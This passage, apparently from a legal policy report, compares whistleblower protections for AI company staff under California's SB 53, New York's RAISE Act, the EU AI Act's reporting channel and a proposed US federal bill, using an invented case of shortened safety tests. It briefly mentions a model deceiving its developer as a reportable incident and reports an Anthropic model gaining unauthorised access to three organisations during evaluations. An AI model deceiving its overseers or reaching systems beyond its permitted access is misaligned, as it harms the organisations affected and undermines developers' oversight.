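A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, or enter into a contract that prevents disclosures protected by section 1102.5. If OpenAI's old exit terms had stopped a tester from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, that part would now be unlawful. These sections do not protect talking to newspapers, so a promise not to criticise the company in one would not be unlawful under them. They also do not mention former employees, so a tester who had already left might have to argue that they apply. Luskin adds that SB 53 still permits arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

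Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights. They can display a permanent notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or write to every covered employee once a year and obtain an acknowledgement. AIWI's interviews suggested that many insiders did not know how their company's system worked, and an annual letter is an easy way to inform some of them.

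### The anonymous internal channel

A frontier developer has to run an internal reporting channel only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, which makes it a "large frontier developer." In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count may well have grown since, because it depended on what the public knew about companies' training runs and the revenue test is reapplied each year.

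The channel must let covered employees report anonymously on the same two subjects. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

The quarterly briefing is the most useful part of the channel for someone reporting an incentive problem, because it brings the complaint to directors, who can change a bonus or a deadline. But they may see it too late to affect the launch in question. The engineer's tests last six days, so her first monthly update could arrive after the model's release, and the briefing even later. The channel is better suited to showing a board that several launches in a row have had the same problem.

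The act also has few rules on anonymity. A company needs some kind of two-way anonymous mailbox to send monthly updates to someone whose name it doesn't know. The act doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter, and the institute expects that companies often could, because so few people may use the channel. The act requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't define the word, so the company's own lawyers could run it.

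An employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly but unreasonably believed there was a danger could therefore use the channel as intended and still have no claim under these sections if the company identified and punished them.

### Burden of proof and remedies

If the company dismisses the engineer a month after her report and blames poor performance, she would have to show in court that the report was probably a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The company would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably stricter test, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a significant change for at-will employees, because the company must have a good reason for the dismissal and be able to prove it.

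She could also ask for an injunction, a court order that could put her back in her job while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding on a temporary order, it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal. Prompt reinstatement would presumably let her unvested shares continue to vest.

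Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) confirms that covered employees can sue over retaliation, but lawyers disagree about whether they can recover compensation. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) interprets the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, while the Institute for Law & AI believes that damages are available. Luskin notes that the act does not explicitly provide for back pay or compensation and expects litigation over the issue.

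The new sections mention only injunctions and fees, but they state that these remedies add to those under other California laws. So a careful lawyer would probably bring several claims together, including one for wrongful discharge, which judges developed for dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks AI employees already have significant rights under that doctrine, without having to meet SB 53's high thresholds.

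The state's Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, according to the institute, which doubts that this would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. The act's better-known penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches of the transparency chapter, not to retaliation.

### What happens at the Attorney General's office

An employee can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which existed before SB 53. The Attorney General's office refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review.

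SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and rivals could not obtain the test schedules by requesting them. The Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the list does not include the identity of the employee who made the report. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the external channels for having no confidentiality requirement. This criticism is too harsh about the first stage of a hotline call but fair about the stages after it.

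The act sets no deadline for the Attorney General to read a report, and the Attorney General does not have to tell the person who filed it what happened to it, though the state has required more of OpenAI in this respect.

The office's options depend on the kind of report it receives. It can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold earns that much in less than a day, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter it more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under this provision.

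A report of danger is harder to act on when no law has been broken. The institute finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The engineer could be fully protected for making a report that nobody has the power to act on, except by passing it on.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Under the codified text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025), the annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or a covered employee's confidentiality.

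This could be the most useful part of the act for addressing incentive problems. Unlike a single account, five accounts of shortened tests from three companies would suggest that competition is leading developers across the industry to shorten tests, and legislators can respond to that. But the act doesn't require the Attorney General to sort reports by subject or company. Because there are so few developers, the office may feel obliged to publish little more than the number of reports. It also doesn't have to include reports that other employees make under the older general law.

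### The developer's own duty to report incidents

Frontier developers have a separate duty to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

| | Covered employee's report | Developer's incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A danger, or a breach of the transparency chapter | A critical safety incident |
| Recipient outside the company | Attorney General or a federal authority | Office of Emergency Services |
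| Deadline | None | 15 days after discovery |
| Must officials review it? | The act sets no such duty | Yes |
| Annual summary from 2027 | By the Attorney General | By the Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but it may choose not to review their reports.

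Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments narrowed several categories to cases of actual harm. Under the developer's duty, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, which can count before it hurts anyone.

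In the invented example, no incident has occurred, so the developer has nothing to send to the office. It must publish a transparency report on launch day. If it is a large developer, the report must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Before then, an employee's report may be the only way for the state to learn about the missing tests.

### The testing example as a danger

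To report the shortened tests as a danger, the engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Cutting the tests from six weeks to six days does not establish this by itself, because the model could still be harmless even though the company will know less about it.

The strength of the engineer's case would depend most on the results of earlier tests. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". If the engineer's employer had published a similar statement about its previous model, and the six days of automated tests showed that the new one was better at biology, she would have a strong case.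 She could name the weapon, the capability and the missing test. If the previous model had been far below the company's threshold and the automated scores had barely changed, she would have evidence of poor practice but little reason to believe that a catastrophe was foreseeable.

The missing tests would be less alarming if a company unsure about its model released it with the same safeguards it would place on one known to be dangerous. The act also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, so the engineer would need to explain what the model provides beyond a textbook.

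The bonus helps explain why the company cut the tests and suggests that it will do so again, but it doesn't make this model more dangerous. An employee whose only evidence was about pay and deadlines would probably fail to qualify for protection.

### The testing example as a breach of the framework

The governor's expert working group had found that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 addresses this gap by requiring a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer that breaches its framework now violates state law.

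The engineer's claim then depends on the framework's wording. Her employer promised testing before release but did not specify a number of days. Six days of automated tests count as testing, so her claim is weak on these facts. It would be strong if the company had promised in its framework to fine-tune each model on biological data, or to bring in outside biologists, before release. The act requires frameworks to describe how the developer uses third parties, but it does not set an amount of outside testing.

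The incentive documents are more useful for showing a breach of the company's framework than for showing the danger. A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how its internal governance ensures that it follows the rules. If the framework lets the safety team delay a launch, a manager's email replying that the date is fixed, whatever the testers think, is evidence of a breach. The bonus helps to show that the review was a formality.

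The claim may also grow stronger, but only once the model is released. If the company's transparency report then describes a thorough biological assessment, the engineer's two schedules suggest that the description is misleading. A misleading description is itself a violation unless it was reasonable and the company made it in good faith.

A company can avoid much of this by drafting its framework carefully. It has 30 days after changing the framework to publish the new version with a justification, and it could launch a model in that time. If the framework lets the company relax a safeguard when a rival does, as OpenAI's did in 2025, doing so on those terms complies with the framework. Bullock and Arnold had warned that protecting reports of broken promises would punish the companies that promised most. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework,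 but companies are still safer if they keep theirs vague.

### The testing example under section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, covers all employees but uses the violation standard, so the engineer must point to a law that her employer may have broken, which SB 53 now provides. If six days breach the published framework, section 1102.5 protects her report of it on the same facts as the new sections do. It still doesn't protect the version of her report that describes only a danger, because that version doesn't allege a violation.

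California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, matters more to employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover. The people who know most about an incentive problem often work in finance, product management or human resources. An accountant who drafted a launch bonus, for example, probably isn't a covered employee, and so would have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 would still protect the accountant for reporting that the company is violating its framework. It also covers reports to a wider range of recipients, including any government agency, and therefore the Office of Emergency Services. Testimony to a public body holding a hearing or investigation is protected too.

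The engineer would do best to report both a danger and a breach to the Attorney General and to attach the page of the framework she thinks the company has ignored.

### How narrow the protections should be

The July 2025 draft of the act protected all employees of large developers and barred those developers from using contracts to stop outside safety firms from taking concerns to the authorities. Its definition of catastrophic risk required 100 deaths or injuries, instead of the later 50, but counted those resulting from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. By September, the draft covered a narrower class of employees and no longer included the provision on outside firms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the new wording left third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses)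 unprotected.

The Institute for Law & AI considers that exclusion serious because AI companies often hire contractors for this work. It also calls the threshold of 50 deaths unprecedented. Read literally, the law would not protect an employee who warned of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Luskin objects that employers will exploit every qualification in court, making cases slow and expensive even for employees who eventually win.

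The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations were the main advocates of narrow drafting. They wanted a clear line and thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where competent people disagree about what is risky. They also saw no need for a special rule for one industry when existing law already protected reports of illegal conduct. The institute, although mostly critical, sees one advantage in limiting the class of employees, since specialists are likely to make better-informed reports.

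The request for a clear line is reasonable, and a specified number of deaths at least provides one. Clarity is a weaker argument for excluding people such as contractors, because a danger is no vaguer when a contractor notices it, and the requirement of reasonable cause already filters out uninformed reports. The claim that existing law was enough is the least convincing, since under section 1102.5 the engineer would have had nothing to report until she found a law that her employer had broken.

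The bill was also kept narrow for a political reason. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the cuts to SB 53 were meant to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the September version, arguing that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The engineer would be reporting a similar incentive.

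### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in September 2025 as protecting contractors as well as employees, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, and giving developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for breaking its transparency rules could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York revised the bill before finalising it, so these terms show what its legislators wanted but may differ from the law that will apply in 2027. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general whistleblower law already extends to contractors and to substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even where the harm threatens only one person,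 so an engineer there would not need to predict 50 deaths to be protected.

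## The European Union's reporting channel at the AI Office

The developers that California regulates also sell their models in Europe, where they have to follow the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. On 24 November 2025 it opened a channel for insiders, which AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) described as the first in the world dedicated to AI professionals. (AIWI had given the Office limited advice on the channel's policies, so it had some stake in the result.)

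### How the tool works

On its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the European Commission invites reports from people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models, or of certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management or supervisory bodies. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers. The tool is therefore open to outside red-teamers and to people who have left, two groups that SB 53 does not mention.

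A reporter can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold her name. She can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without identifying herself. Answering questions matters more for an incentive problem than for most incidents. AI Office staff who receive two test schedules and a bonus letter, for example, will want to know whether the company moved the missing tests to another team.

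Three staff members receive all reports, according to AIWI, and they need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to give an update on results within three months, or six at most.

The Commission asked for information about practices that may violate the act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The engineer could therefore send in her papers without first working out which rule her employer had broken. The law might not protect her for doing so, because its protection is narrower than the Commission's invitation.

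Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) compares the whistleblower tool with the two other channels the Office runs.

| Channel | Who may use it | Anonymous? | Accepts reports about the duties of general-purpose model providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No |
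| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | No | Yes |

The complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers, so a campaign group that heard about the six days of tests could not use it to report them. The Office depends on insiders, and to some extent on business customers, for such complaints.

### Whom the Directive protects

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). A directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, so an engineer in Dublin would rely on an Irish statute and one in Paris on a French one.

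The Directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, contractors' staff, former staff and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report, and "facilitators" who helped the reporter in confidence. An accountant who drafted a launch bonus would have the same protection as an engineer who ran the tests, whereas under SB 53 the accountant probably has none.

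A reporter must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. This is a form of the violation standard, but the Directive defines a breach more broadly than American law usually does. Its definition can include lawful conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of an EU rule, and breaches that have not happened yet but are "very likely to occur".

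Both extensions help someone who reports an incentive problem. A bonus for launching on time is presumably legal, but if it leads staff to treat a compulsory risk assessment as a formality, the engineer could argue that it defeats the purpose of the assessment. Her employer would reply that Article 87 mentions only "infringements" of the act, and the point seems untested.

If her employer then dismissed her, she would have to prove that she made the report and that she suffered harm. The court would presume that the dismissal was retaliation, and the employer would have to show that it had good grounds. In California she would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Under the Directive, retaliation also includes less obvious harm, such as a withheld promotion, a poor reference or an informal agreement across the industry not to hire someone. Member states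 must provide full compensation, which SB 53 does not explicitly offer.

A reporter does not violate a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and no contract can waive these rights, even through an arbitration clause. She is also not liable for how she obtained the documents unless doing so was itself a crime, so she could copy a schedule she uses at work but not break into her manager's email account.

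### Deadlines and going public

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days, and give feedback within a further three months. National authorities have similar deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. Employees may report to an authority without first reporting to the company. The authorities' deadlines do not bind the AI Office, but it chose to adopt them for its own tool.

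These deadlines are too long to save a testing period of six days, but they are still useful to the engineer, because a missed one can give her the right to go public. The Directive protects public disclosure in three situations:

- The person reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage could be irreversible.
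- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

SB 53 has nothing like this. The engineer could rely on the second situation if the automated tests gave her reason to think the model would help people make biological weapons. The third would be harder to rely on. She could argue that no agency can act within six days, but the Directive's examples are hidden evidence and an authority that colludes with the company, which are much worse than slowness.

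### What changed on 2 August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no legal protection against retaliation. The Commission warned in its FAQ that the law did not yet protect people whose employers punished them for breaching a non-disclosure agreement by reporting a violation of the AI Act. Protection under the Directive began on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. AIWI argued that insiders might already have had protection, since the Directive covers product safety and the AI Act is a product safety law. A lawyer could reasonably have argued this after a dismissal, but few employees would have wanted to risk their jobs on that argument while the Commission was telling them they were not yet protected.

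### Staff employed outside the EU

Many employees of frontier developers work in the United States. They may use the tool, but on AIWI's reading the protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. No court is known to have confirmed this, but it fits the way the Directive works, which is by requiring member states to change their own employment law. An Irish or French court can't easily reinstate someone in a job in San Francisco. Staff in a London office would have the same problem, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

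Californian law is unlikely to protect someone who reports only a breach of the EU's AI Act to the AI Office. SB 53 doesn't list the office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 concerns breaches of American law. AIWI suggests that some Americans could get protection from the SEC's whistleblower programme if their information shows that the company misled shareholders, but they would need to follow a separate procedure.

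An engineer in San Francisco who wanted the AI Office to see her documents would therefore be wise to send them to California's Attorney General as well. She would then have made a report that California law may protect. That protection would be incomplete, since her employer could claim it dismissed her for the European report instead.

Otherwise she would depend on anonymity, which is hard to keep when only a dozen people know both schedules. If the Office asked her employer why six weeks became six days, the company would know that someone had talked. The Office could instead ask several developers for the test schedules of all their recent models, which would hide the source and show whether the problem was common.

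The gap is worse for incentive problems than for incidents. A model can fail anywhere, so an employee in Paris may notice an incident. But headquarters usually sets bonuses and launch dates, so at most large developers the people who have the relevant documents work where the Directive doesn't protect them.

### What the Code of Practice requires on risk culture

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks that stem from what those models can do. It leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into commitments and more specific measures. Under Measure 8.3, companies should promote a healthy risk culture.

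ASIS International, an association of security professionals, paraphrases several of the Code's examples of this: leaders set the right tone; staff have incentives, and enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments; and people use the internal reporting channels, and the company responds properly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, cites another example, telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance by publishing it. Under the measure, not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks is also a sign of a healthy culture.

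So the Code makes incentives themselves relevant to compliance, whereas under SB 53 the engineer's bonus letter only helps explain why the company cut the tests. Under Measure 8.3, the AI Office could ask how a bonus for launching on time discourages excessive risk-taking among the people who decide whether a model is safe. The manager's reply that the date is fixed also matters, because it suggests that the testers lack the independence the measure describes.

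However, these are examples of a healthy culture, not separate duties. A launch bonus alone would hardly prove that a company had broken the Code, because the company could point to its hotline, its published policy and its chief executive's speeches about safety. Measure 8.3 also deals with a company's own culture, so it offers little to someone whose complaint is that rivals are forcing everyone to hurry.

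### Who signed, and what the Code can enforce

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta is not on the list, and it announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

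The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to it. Companies that don't sign need to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Staff at Meta, which didn't sign, can't cite a promise under Measure 8.3, but they can still report any breach of the company's duties under Article 55.

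Samwald and colleagues state, however, that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act, and presumably a company can also miss one measure without breaking the law. This affects the reporter because Article 87 protects reports of infringements of the act. The engineer would therefore do better to write that a bonus and a deadline led her employer to skip part of the risk assessment that Article 55 requires. She can cite Measure 8.3 in support, but she should not rely only on a claim that the company has an unhealthy risk culture.

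### Six days of tests under the Code

If the engineer's employer has signed the Code, she can cite commitments more specific than the vague promise of testing in the company's own framework. The Code distinguishes between "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, which a company runs at chosen points throughout a model's life, and a full assessment of systemic risk, which it must complete before it places the model on the market. In the full assessment, the company identifies each risk, analyses it (partly by testing the model) and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Six days of automated tests look much more like a lighter-touch evaluation than a full assessment.

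Her employer's best defence is that the Code allows it to reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". If biologists tested the previous model thoroughly and the new one differs little, six days may be enough to check the differences. The engineer would then have to show that the new model is better at biology, as she would in a danger report under SB 53.

The company also has to review its own framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence has materially slipped. The review must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. If the company departed from the framework to launch before a rival, it would have to record that reason, and documents the engineer had already sent to the AI Office could reveal an omission. The AI Office receives each signatory's framework without redactions, so it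 can check her account against passages that the public never sees.

The channel is weak before a model's release because Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. During the six days, the company could therefore say that it had not infringed anything. The engineer could answer that the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur, and that a fixed launch date makes this one likely. That may be enough to protect her, but the Office would have no infringement to act on until the model is on sale in the EU. A company could also launch in the United States first and finish its European assessment later.

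### What the AI Office can do with a report

An official who finds the engineer's report credible has considerably broader powers to act on it than California's Attorney General. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the steps the Office can take. It can first demand documents and other information from the developer and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

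The second step suits the testing example well, since the Office could arrange the biological tests that the company left out, though it would need qualified people to do so. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026 to deal with every major developer that sells in Europe.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. An order that took a model off the European market would also remove the benefit of cutting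 tests to launch early.

The Office's power to question people is less certain. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises for AI systems, the finished products, but not for the models underneath them. This is a drawback in cases about incentives, because documents alone rarely prove them. The Office also oversees products that a developer builds on its own model, so it might be able to use these powers by investigating the developer's chatbot.

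### What it has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives it as the 24th. In one set of requests, the Office asked about security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Mondaq, a model provider that ignores one can face the full fine.

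In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the act excludes testing before release and both incidents happened during evaluations, although the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

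These requests followed incidents that the companies had already made public, and nothing published suggests that a whistleblower prompted the requests. The questions about external evaluation could still help someone like the engineer, because an insider can use documents to contradict what a developer tells the Office about its testing. The Office does not seem to have announced a fine or a corrective order against a model provider since then.

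The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool or what happened to their reports. The Directive requires member states to provide annual statistics on reports to national authorities, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office.

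## The proposed federal whistleblower law and whistleblower office

Most people who know a frontier developer's bonus terms and launch dates work in the United States, where no general federal law protects private employees who report a public danger. Congress has instead passed laws for particular groups, such as railway workers, civil servants and people who report securities fraud. An employee of an AI developer can sometimes frame a complaint to fall under one of these laws, as with the SEC's rules, but they usually don't cover a warning that a lawful model is dangerous.

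*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will draw their own conclusions. A better law would specify what each side has to prove, though it wouldn't reveal which account is true.

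Senator Chuck Grassley questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024. In May 2025, he introduced a whistleblower bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It is the first federal bill written specifically for people inside AI companies.

### Whom and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. The employer can be anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, so the bill applies well beyond frontier developers, for example to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Protection doesn't depend on the person's job, so the accountant who drafted a launch bonus would have the same protection as the engineer who ran the tests.

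The bill protects reports on two subjects:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign government, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

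The definition of an AI violation combines a violation standard with a form of the danger standard. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths for the danger. As Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees don't have to prove that anyone broke a law. They must reasonably believe that what they report is a vulnerability or a violation.

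Under the bill, whistleblowers can report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Writing to a senator therefore counts, which SB 53 leaves unclear. Inside the company, they can report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation, but not people who talk to journalists.

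### From the Labor Department to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures that the bill borrows from an existing law for aviation workers. Once she showed that her report contributed to the retaliation, the burden of proof would shift to her employer, as it does under SB 53. If the Secretary hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and she hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

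The bill would give an employee six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she learned the key facts, but never more than ten. But she can reach the court only through the Labor Department, and the aviation law gives people 90 days to complain there. The bill doesn't clearly replace that deadline, so a careful employee would treat 90 days as the real limit.

A whistleblower who wins her case gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't force her into arbitration or mediation first. SB 53 doesn't guarantee back pay or freedom from arbitration.

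### The testing example under the federal bill

The first half of the definition of an AI violation covers breaches of federal law. It would be almost useless to the engineer whose six weeks of tests were cut to six days, because no federal statute sets how long a frontier developer must test. If her employer had promised in its published framework to bring in outside biologists, dropping them would violate SB 53, but that is a state law. To rely on this half of the definition, she would need to find a federal offence, such as a misleading statement to investors about the tests.

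The second half suits her better because the federal bill's wording, though odd, covers how the company responded to a danger. Under SB 53's danger standard, the bonus letter and the manager's email only help explain why the company cut the tests. Under the federal bill, a manager's reply that the date is fixed is evidence of the company's response, so documents about incentives would become part of the claim itself.

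But she would have to show a failure to respond as well as a danger, and the company could point to its six days of automated tests as a response. A court might also find that her first message to her manager reported a danger but no failure to respond, because nobody had yet had a chance to respond. Her position would improve once the manager had refused, so a cautious lawyer might tell her to object again at that point.

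The danger must still be specific. As in California, a launch bonus and a short schedule would not be enough without some sign that the model could help people make biological weapons. But the bill requires only that AI "may pose" the danger, which is somewhat easier to meet for a tester whose employer has cancelled the tests that would have shown whether it does.

Her easiest claim would be about security. Suppose the rush to launch had also led the company to postpone a fix to the system that guards the model's weights. She could report that as a vulnerability without showing any danger to the public or citing a law. So the bill makes it easier to report a deadline that weakens security than one that weakens biological testing, although the second could do as much harm.

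### How far the bill has got

The bill has had supporters in both parties throughout. The American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists two Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the Senate, and one Republican and six Democrats for the House version. The tracker shows no action in either chamber after the bill was introduced.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. The office also cites AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for it.

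In late September 2026 Grassley tried to get round the delay by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual stages, but any single senator can stop it (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). In the case CBS News reported, one senator blocked a separate bill, on the energy costs of data centres, a day after the House had passed it by 417 votes to 3.

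Grassley's attempt evidently failed. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Published accounts don't seem to identify who objected or why.

That month, Senator Rand Paul blocked a different AI bill, Senator John Kennedy's proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Nothing published links him to the objection to Grassley's bill.

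This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't become law by then, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and persuade a new committee to take it up.

### What its supporters would change

The most detailed published criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to pass. In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, proposed amendments. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasons for them.

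| Subject | Bill as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The employer must have failed to respond appropriately | The danger alone is enough |
| Breach of law | Federal law only | Also state laws on AI |
| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Also people given access to a model under a written agreement |
| Lost pay | Doubled, with no mention of equity | Equity expressly included |
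| Proof | Employee shows that the report contributed | Presumption of retaliation for 90 days after the report |
| Contracts | Employees can't waive their rights | Employers may not use contracts to discourage reports |
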